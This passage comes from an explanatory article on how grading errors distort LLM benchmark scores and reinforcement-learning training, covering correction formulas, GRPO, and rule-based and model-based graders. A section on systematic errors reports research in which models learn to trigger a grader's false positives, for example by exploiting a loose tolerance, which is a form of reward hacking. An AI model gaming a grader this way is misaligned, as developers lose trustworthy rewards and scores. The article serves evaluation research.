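| Model A | 80% | 15% | 1% | 68.2% |
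| Model B | 76% | 5% | 1% | 72.4% |

Model A's true accuracy is four points higher than the other model's, but its graded score is four points lower. It would have scored lower even with a false-negative rate of 10%. False negatives can easily erase a small lead because they remove a percentage of a model's correct answers, and a strong model has many correct answers.

When Hugging Face regraded the Open LLM Leaderboard, some model families' scores more than doubled, while the average model gained less than five points. *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that string-based scores on GQA and POPE, two tests of questions about images, moved by 40 to 88 points when the prompt didn't match the answer format that the grader expected. Scores from a language model trained as a grader moved by only a few points on the same outputs.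 A grader's false-negative rate therefore depends on the prompt and the model being graded, so a published rate for the grader alone may not apply to other prompts or models.

*BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-banking tasks, seems to give a more reassuring result. Its developers estimated how often their grader erred on each category of criterion, then simulated 500 new sets of verdicts with those errors added. The top two models kept their places every time, and only the closely scored models in third to fifth place changed order. But the simulation used the same error rates for every model and treated the errors as independent, so they mostly averaged out. It shows that random errors would rarely disturb a clear lead. It couldn't detect an error that affects one model's habits more than another's, which is the kind that caused the swap in the table. (The grader there also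 checks detailed criteria instead of a short final answer.)

### Correcting a score

If the error rates are known, the formula can be solved for the true accuracy:

a = (observed accuracy − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With a score of 52%, an FNR of 14% and an FPR of 1%, it gives 0.51/0.85, or 60%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the two rates from a calibration set, a sample of responses that people have labelled.

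The calibration set has to be fairly large. Suppose a researcher checks 100 correct responses and finds that the grader rejected 14. The 95% confidence interval for the false-negative rate then runs from about 8.5% to 22%, so correcting the raw score of 52% could give an accuracy anywhere from 56% to 66%. The limited number of test questions adds further uncertainty.

The formula also assumes that the rates from the calibration set hold for the responses being corrected. If a researcher labels only one model's responses to save money and uses those rates for every model, the correction can't fix a ranking that grading errors have reversed. It subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same J, which keeps the scores in the same order and widens the gap between them. For example, correcting both models in the last table with an FNR of 10% would give Model A 75.5% and Model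 B 80.3%, so Model B, the less accurate model, would lead by more than before. Correcting each model with its own rates recovers its true accuracy.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that one model-based grader, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, had a J of 0.09 for responses from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for responses from Qwen 2.5 7B. In one biology comparison, a shared correction put the worse model ahead with high confidence. The correction divides by J, so a J this small magnifies any mismatch several times. Rule-based graders in mathematics usually have a J above 0.8, so they magnify it much less, but the bias remains. Fiedler advises estimating J separately for each model and checking that the values are close before sharing a correction. That requires labels for every model, so sharing the correction saves much less work.

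### Attempts that teach nothing

In training, the grader's result is the reward. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares each attempt's reward with the average across a group of attempts at the same problem. Attempts above the average become more likely and those below it become less likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and three are correct. The table shows each attempt's reward minus the group average, before GRPO rescales the difference.

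| Grader accepts | Average reward | Accepted attempts | Correct but rejected attempts | Wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three correct attempts | 0.375 | +0.625 | none | −0.375 |
| Two of the three | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| None of them | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

When the grader rejects one correct attempt, training pushes the model away from a correct answer. When it rejects all three attempts at a problem, each attempt's reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

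*TinyV* measured how often this happens while training Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 hard problems, with eight attempts at each. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct attempt for 50% of the problems. When the language models rechecked the attempts, the figure fell to 35%. By that count, about three in ten of the problems for which Prime Verifier accepted no attempt had a correct one that the model could have learned from. Such problems are valuable for training because the model solves them only occasionally.

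The choice of problems may have made this worse. The researchers selected problems that models rarely solved, and some of those success rates came from the same rule-based grader. If the grader rejects correct answers to an easy problem, the problem looks hard, so a filter for hard problems will tend to select problems that the grader marks incorrectly.

A group is more likely to lose all its correct attempts when grading errors cluster. If a grader rejects 20% of correct attempts and its errors are independent, a group with three correct attempts loses all of them 0.8% of the time. If the grader always treats the three alike, the group loses them all 20% of the time. Correct attempts at one problem usually have the same answer in similar notation, so the 20% figure may be closer to the truth. Xin estimated a correlation of 0.53 between grading errors within groups of eight attempts, where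 0 would mean independence. Xin notes that some of the correlation may come from the difficulty of the problem instead of the form of the answer.

In Xin's data, 67% of groups had identical rewards under exact match, and so gave no training signal. Under the most flexible rules the figure was still 65%, because the model failed many of the problems on every attempt. This suggests that grading errors aren't the main reason for groups without a signal, at least for a weak model. Changing from one of the four sets of rules to another reversed the direction of learning for at least one attempt in at most 0.83% of groups. That figure underestimates the effect of grading because it leaves out errors common to all four sets.

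### What a better grader adds

The most direct test of how grading errors affect training is to train the same model twice with different graders. *From Accuracy to Robustness* trained Qwen2.5-7B once with Math-Verify alone and once with a small language model added to recheck every answer Math-Verify rejected. *TinyV* made a similar comparison with Prime Verifier and its own small checking model, also called TinyV.

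| Model and training problems | Test | Rules only | Rules plus model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, DeepScaleR | average of six mathematics benchmarks | 55.0 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Skywork-OR1 | average of six mathematics benchmarks | 58.7 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general science | GPQA-Diamond | 41.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Big-Math | average of four mathematics benchmarks | 51.8 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Big-Math | average of four mathematics benchmarks | 57.2 | 60.0 |

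The gains are all in the same direction, and they are largest on the science questions, where Math-Verify had missed more than half of the correct answers. But they are small compared with the 14 points that Qwen2.5-7B gained from training on DeepScaleR with the imperfect grader, starting from an average of 41.0 on the six benchmarks. The extra 2.3 points took 25.7% more training time, while TinyV's checks added only 6%.

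The exact sizes may not be reliable. *From Accuracy to Robustness* reports figures for the best checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from each run, and choosing the best of many adds some luck. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so a difference of 3.6 points is about seven questions.

Most of the Big-Math gain comes from one benchmark, which *TinyV* assembled from problems that are hard to grade. On the other three benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averages 49.5 with rules only and 49.7 with the checking model, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gains 1.6 points. These figures may understate the benefit, because Prime Verifier graded those three benchmarks and would have rejected some correct answers in forms the model had learned from training with the other grader. False negatives therefore seem to slow training only a little on easily graded mathematics, and to matter more when the answers are varied.

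### Random errors and errors a model can learn to trigger

Some studies of imperfect rewards find that training still works when a large share of the grader's verdicts are wrong, while others report that it collapses. Gupta and Joshi argue in a survey published in October 2026 that most of these results are consistent once random errors are distinguished from systematic ones. Random errors depend only on whether the response is right. Systematic errors depend on something else about the response, such as its format. A model can learn to produce or avoid that feature, whereas random errors give it no such feature to learn.

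Random errors multiply the learning signal by J, as they do the differences between benchmark scores. In theory, learning is about 15% slower with a J of 0.85 and stops with a J of zero, and with a negative J the model learns to be wrong. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested this in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* by training Qwen3-8B to write short programs. For each problem, they reversed the results of all attempts with a set probability. At a probability of 20%, the trained model scored within one point of its score with correct rewards, though the confidence interval extends to a loss of 2.9 points. At 30%, it scored about two points lower.

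Reversing the rewards for a whole group reverses its training signal, so when 20% of groups are reversed, correct signals still outnumber reversed ones by four to one. Reversing 10% of individual attempts did more harm, lowering the best score by 3.6 points, though Plesner and colleagues ran that version only twice. Models also differ in how much reward error they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500, instead of 76%, when 40% of problems had reversed rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

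A rule-based grader repeats its mistakes rather than making them at random, so a model that tries many answers gets consistent evidence about what the rules reward. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied the consequences by adding deliberate errors to an otherwise perfect grader for decimal addition and subtraction.

When their grader rejected correct answers that used a certain format, the models stopped using that format and took longer to reach about the same final accuracy. False negatives of this type are therefore partly self-correcting. The change of format can look like better reasoning, as with the CRISP-trained models.

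False positives that a model could learn to trigger did lasting damage. In one experiment, the grader accepted any answer within a fixed relative error of the right one. The model learned to get close, and after about 50 training steps the grader was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Almost every attempt then earned full reward, so the model had little left to learn from, and its accuracy stalled below the level that correct rewards produced. The same could happen if a developer trained a model on exact arithmetic with a loose tolerance like the 5% used for charts.

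Other planted false positives made accuracy fall to almost zero, sometimes even when they were very rare at the start. A low false-positive rate before training therefore doesn't guarantee that training will go well, because the rate can rise as the model changes. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended on whether the model could easily learn the rewarded behaviour and whether that behaviour interfered with solving the problem.

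Not every false positive leads to this. In an experiment by Gupta and Joshi, programming tests that accepted some incorrect programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2, and the errors didn't grow during training. But in another experiment that held J constant, false positives lowered final scores slightly more than false negatives did. Scores were 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 for a correct grader. This is some support for using strict rules in training, provided they don't reject so many correct answers that the model has nothing to learn from.

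The evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, few used one with more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The clearest results on systematic errors come from experiments in which researchers planted the errors, so they show what such errors can do but not how often graders in ordinary use cause training to plateau or collapse.

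## Model-based graders, and how to check a rule-based one

A human marker would easily recognise most of the correct answers that rules reject, such as "half a centimetre a minute" for 0.5. A model-based grader uses a language model to get the same flexibility. The prompt usually contains the question, the reference answer and the response, and the model outputs a verdict such as "correct" or "incorrect". The model can use the question to work out that "5 mm" is a correct answer to the snail problem and "5 cm" is not. Programmers don't have to list the units, aliases and notations in advance.

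### Agreement with people on short factual answers

Ho and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.17 between exact match and human verdicts on 1,288 answers. They also tried three language models as judges of the same answers. Each judge's prompt contained six worked examples, followed by the question, the passage, the reference answer and the response. Eight models wrote the answers, so the table also gives the lowest and highest correlation across the eight models.

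| Grader | Average correlation with human verdicts | Range over the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.17 | 0.04 to 0.27 |
| F1 of at least 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.24 to 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.65 | 0.59 to 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 0.55 to 0.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.95 |

When most answers are correct, correlation makes exact match look worse than it is. Suppose 95 of 100 answers are right, and exact match accepts 55 of them with no false positives. Its correlation with the true verdicts is only 0.25.

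Still, the choice of grader can change which model scores higher. On Quoref, a set of questions about whom or what a passage refers to, Qwen 2 7B scored 33.7% by exact match and Mixtral 8x7B scored 13.9%. When the Qwen 2.5 judge rechecked the answers that exact match had rejected, Mixtral's score rose to 81.2% and Qwen 2 7B's to 61.1%.

The choice of judge also affects the score. Mistral 7B's answers to the same questions scored 57.9% with the Qwen judge and 80.5% with the Llama judge. Ho and colleagues found that judges graded numbers and dates well and occupations less well, and found no sign that a judge favoured its own answers. Only one person labelled each answer, so the study doesn't measure how often two people would have disagreed.

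### Mathematics and the sciences

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested graders on harder material in *VerifyBench*. They collected 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, had the reasoning model QwQ-32B answer them, and had experts label each response. The graders included general models and models trained specifically to grade.

The four graders in the table could read the whole response and write up to about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before giving a verdict. The last column is a rough estimate calculated from the other figures and the share of correct responses.

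| Grader | Type | Accuracy | Recall | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify 8B | trained to grade | 90.1% | 85.5% | about 6% |
| General-verifier | trained to grade | 79.0% | 93.0% | about a third |
| Qwen3-14B | general | 91.1% | 93.7% | about 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | general | 81.9% | 93.5% | about 28% |

Li and colleagues conclude that trained graders are stricter and more accurate, while general models recognise more correct answers but accept more wrong ones. The table only partly supports this, and the particular model seems to matter more than whether it was trained to grade. General-verifier, which was trained to grade, is the most lenient of the four, and Qwen3-14B, a general model, had the highest overall accuracy in this setting.

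Results also varied by subject, with xVerify 8B accepting 96.5% of the correct chemistry answers but only 55.8% of the correct mathematics answers. Chemistry suits a model-based grader because a normalisation rule doesn't match "NaCl" to "sodium chloride". Li and colleagues don't report results for a rule-based grader on the same responses, so their figures don't show in which subjects rules would have done better.

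Model-based graders, like parsers, can fail to return a verdict. When Li and colleagues limited the graders' output to eight tokens, the models that reason before answering produced no valid verdicts on full responses.

Letting a grader reason before it gives a verdict improves accuracy but takes more compute. *PRIME* (2026) tests graders on solutions in mathematics and engineering, where judging a solution often requires following its derivation. Qwen3-4B was 75.2% accurate and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 88.6% accurate. A version of Qwen3-4B that reasons first beat the ordinary version by more than eight percentage points. *PRIME* estimates the compute for a verdict by multiplying the number of parameters the model uses by the number of tokens it writes, so the estimate increases with both model size and the length of the reasoning.

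Anthropic lists two other drawbacks of model-based graders: their verdicts can vary between runs, and they need calibration against human graders. *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that some model-based graders can also be misled into accepting wrong answers.

### Rules first, then a model

A two-stage grader accepts whatever the rules accept and sends the rest to a language model. This saves money and limits the model's mistakes to answers that the rules rejected. The second stage can recover false negatives, but it can also add false positives, and it can't remove the rules' own false positives because those answers never reach it.

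*StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this design for physics problems from textbooks and olympiads. It has separate rules for nine types of answer, including numbers, equations, intervals and short phrases. A DeepSeek model then rechecks every answer the rules reject. The paper reports each stage's results for 6,720 answers that Qwen3-8B gave to olympiad problems.

| | Model accepts | Model rejects | Total |
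|---|---|---|---|
| Rules accept | 739 (assumed) | 0 (assumed) | 739 |
| Rules reject | 1,753 | 4,228 | 5,981 |
| Total | 2,492 | 4,228 | 6,720 |

The rules alone would have accepted 11.0% of the answers, and the two stages together accepted 37.1%. Chen and colleagues report that the rules have a precision of 1 and a recall of 29.65%, using the two-stage verdict as the ground truth. The recall is the 739 answers accepted by the rules divided by the 2,492 accepted by either stage.

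The reported precision is 739/739, or 1. The model did not check the answers that the rules accepted, so Chen and colleagues count them all as correct, an assumption they state. If 50 of the 739 were wrong, the reported precision would still be 1.

The recall figure depends on the model's verdicts. If a fifth of the 1,753 recovered answers were wrong, the rules' recall would be about 35%. If the model also rejected some correct answers, recall would be lower. Part of the gap may come from the model's looser standard, since its instructions allow an error of about 2% on estimation problems. But many recovered answers were rearranged equations, or intervals written as inequalities, which rules often fail to match.

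People can test the assumption directly by checking some of the answers that the rules accepted. *Diagram-MMU* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific diagrams, ran a similar check. Its rules attach a confidence score to each verdict, and a model rechecks the uncertain ones. People agreed with 99.2% of 130 rule verdicts and 94.3% of 70 model verdicts. Almost all of the 130 answers were correct, so the check provides little evidence about how the rules treat wrong answers. One disagreement in 130 is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4%. *Beyond Scalars* (2026) has a similar two-stage grader but reports a human check only of the model's verdicts, with over 95% agreement on 100 responses.

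Another useful test is whether the conclusions hold without the model-based grader. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) measured how accurately AI agents fill in the fields of bibliography entries. Exact or normalised matching settled 94.1% of the fields, and scoring only those fields left the ranking of models unchanged.

The same work shows that a judge model's errors can be systematic. A person relabelled 521 of the fields sent to the judge and disagreed with it on 102. Two recurring patterns explained 66 of the disagreements. In one, the judge treated a preprint's identifier as fabricated when the reference gave the published version of the paper.

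### Why StudyBench trains on the rules alone

Chen and colleagues use both stages to score models but only the rules to provide rewards in training, to avoid reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model learns to satisfy the grader without solving the problem, as in the experiments with deliberately faulty graders.

By their own count, using only the rules would give no reward to about 70% of the answers that the two stages accept. That could leave many problems with no rewarded attempt, and in the previous section's experiments, adding a small checking model to the rules gave better results. Using only rules seems safer when nobody has tested how the judge behaves during training, but it isn't always better.

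### Which kind of grader to prefer

Anthropic recommends deterministic graders where possible, language models where they are necessary or add useful flexibility, and people for further validation. Ho and colleagues are more favourable to models, arguing that a language-model judge can replace exact match and F1 for questions about a passage, though ideally it would run only when exact match fails. Li and colleagues suggest screening answers with a lenient general model, then checking them with a stricter trained grader. This protects better against false positives but uses a language model on every answer.

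Taking the type of answer into account reduces the conflict between these recommendations. In *StudyBench*, the rules and the model agreed almost perfectly on multiple-choice and true/false questions, so using a model there would add little. Rules also suit whole numbers, and function-call arguments when the receiving software is just as strict. Two-stage grading suits formulas, physical quantities and names, because many answers match directly and the rest vary in ways that are hard to list. Paragraph-long explanations need a model or a person from the start.

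Evaluators shouldn't choose what a benchmark tests by how easy it is to grade automatically. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that automation can push evaluators towards abilities that a machine can easily score. It therefore recommends making the decision to automate grading an explicit step in the design.

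### Testing the grader before testing a model

The simplest check is to grade each reference answer against itself. The tester writes the answer in the required format and runs the whole grader on it, including extraction. Every answer should pass, but Xin cites a Hugging Face figure of about 94% for one mathematics grader. This check would also expose GAIA's problem with the reference answer "Nan". Anthropic similarly advises that each agent task should have a known solution that passes every grader.

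*Skywork Open Reasoner 1* kept only the training problems where Math-Verify could extract an answer from the worked solution and match it to the stored answer. This filter removes problems with wrong reference answers, but it also removes problems with correct ones that Math-Verify can't read, so someone should read the problems that fail before deleting them.

A grader that accepted everything would pass this first check. The tester therefore also needs rewrites that keep the meaning and near-misses that change it. For the snail question, with a reference answer of 0.5 centimetres per minute, a short test set might look like this:

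| Response | Right verdict | Fault that it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| FINAL ANSWER: 0.50 | accept | comparing numbers only as text |
| `**FINAL ANSWER**: 0.5` | accept | a marker pattern that bold type breaks |
| FINAL ANSWER: 1/2 cm. | accept | no rule for fractions, units or full stops |
| FINAL ANSWER: -0.5 | reject | deleting the minus sign as punctuation |
| FINAL ANSWER: 50 | reject | a percentage rule applied to every number |
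| FINAL ANSWER: 0.5 m | reject | deleting units without converting them |
| FINAL ANSWER: 0.5 or 2 | reject | taking the first number and ignoring the rest |
| (an unfinished response that mentions 0.5) | reject | a fallback that searches the reasoning |

For some rewrites of an answer, the benchmark's designer must decide whether the grader should accept them. Xin therefore puts boxes, units and opening words such as "The answer is" in a separate class. Across three of the graders in that audit, acceptance rates ranged from 0% to 75.1% for boxed answers and from 0% to 100% for answers in scientific notation. Xin doesn't count these differences as defects, but they matter to anyone who swaps one grader for another.

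The tester should count crashes and timeouts separately from rejections. Xin ran every comparison in its own process with a five-second limit, so one crash couldn't stop the audit.

### Reading real responses

Invented tests cover only the faults that the tester thought of, so someone also has to read a sample of real responses, both accepted and rejected. Suppose a grader accepted 600 of 1,000 responses. A reader checks 50 of the accepted ones and finds one wrong, then checks 50 of the rejected ones and finds ten correct. At those rates, the grader accepted about 12 wrong answers and rejected about 80 correct ones. The model's accuracy is therefore about 67% instead of 60%, and the grader's false-negative rate is about 12% (80 of 668). These estimates are rough because the samples are small.

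Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, show how much such reading can uncover. They studied graders for multiple-choice questions about images, including the grader for MMAD, a benchmark of industrial inspection. When a response names no option, MMAD's grader picks the option with the closest spelling, even if the match is poor. When asked whether a part was defective, one model replied, "The object is a nail." The grader matched this to "Yes" and marked it correct.

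Hasan and Lwowski gave human readers the question, the options and the response, but not the reference answer or any grader's verdict. This kept the readers from reading the right answer into a vague response. Each reader recorded which option the model had chosen, or that it had chosen none or several. A language model did the same task, and its label matched the human one on 127 of 130 responses.

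Of those responses, 110 did not follow the required format. The model had chosen an option in only 23% of them, but MMAD's rule marked 72% correct. A strict rule that accepts only letters wrongly rejected the 17% that gave the right answer in words. Across all 1,670 questions, switching between the two rules changed two models' scores by 21 and 22 points. It didn't change the scores of the three models that always answered with a letter, so testing only those models would not have revealed the problem.

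Anthropic also recommends reading transcripts regularly and checking that each failure seems fair. It adds that if a strong model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task or its grader is usually broken.

### How Skywork chose a mathematics grader

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* describes using such checks to choose among five rule-based graders. The team first examined by hand how each grader parsed and judged a small set of problems with their solutions and answers. They ruled out Qwen's grader because it lost exponents, and Prime Verifier because it sometimes stalled.

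The team then ran the remaining three graders on a DeepSeek model's responses to competition-style problems. For each problem, it compared how many attempts each grader accepted, and used human judgement to interpret the differences. The original MATH grader and the one from the DeepScaleR project made more errors of both kinds than Math-Verify. Two versions of Math-Verify differed only trivially.

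The final grader uses Math-Verify to parse the answer given after the reasoning. If the parsed text is identical to the reference answer, the grader accepts it. Otherwise, it runs Math-Verify's full comparison, with the reference answer in a box.

The procedure takes little effort and is easy to copy, but the report gives no error rates, so readers can't tell how large Math-Verify's advantage was. The comparison may also have favoured Math-Verify if it used problems that the team had already filtered with that library. The team acknowledges that Math-Verify can still fail on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers.

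### What to publish with a score

Readers can judge a score only if they know how the grader produced it, and standards for reporting this are new. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments from the US standards agency, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A useful report would include at least the following:

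- **The prompt**, including the format instruction and any examples.
- **The extraction rule**, including its fallbacks and whether it keeps the first or last match. Hasan and Lwowski found that MMAD's thirteen scoring scripts differ on this point, and that the difference moved one reasoning model's score by 9.5 points.
- **The comparison**, including the normalisation rules, tolerances and treatment of lists. If a model does part of the grading, the report should name it and print its prompt.
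- **The version** of the grader and of the software it depends on. Xin, for example, specifies Math-Verify 0.9.0 and the exact release of the parsing software beneath it, because other releases behave differently.
- **The raw outputs**, with the verdict on each one.

Biderman and colleagues recommend publishing the evaluation code, since a description can omit small details that change the score. Hasan and Lwowski recommend also reporting the score under at least two grading rules and the share of responses that broke the format. Under the governments' guidance, evaluators should use the same grader for every model. If they change the grader during the work, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

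Raw outputs are the most useful item on the list, because other people can regrade them without paying to run the model again. They should include each full response and whether it ended normally. If a file contains only the extracted answers, nobody can tell whether a blank means the model gave no answer or the program failed to extract one.
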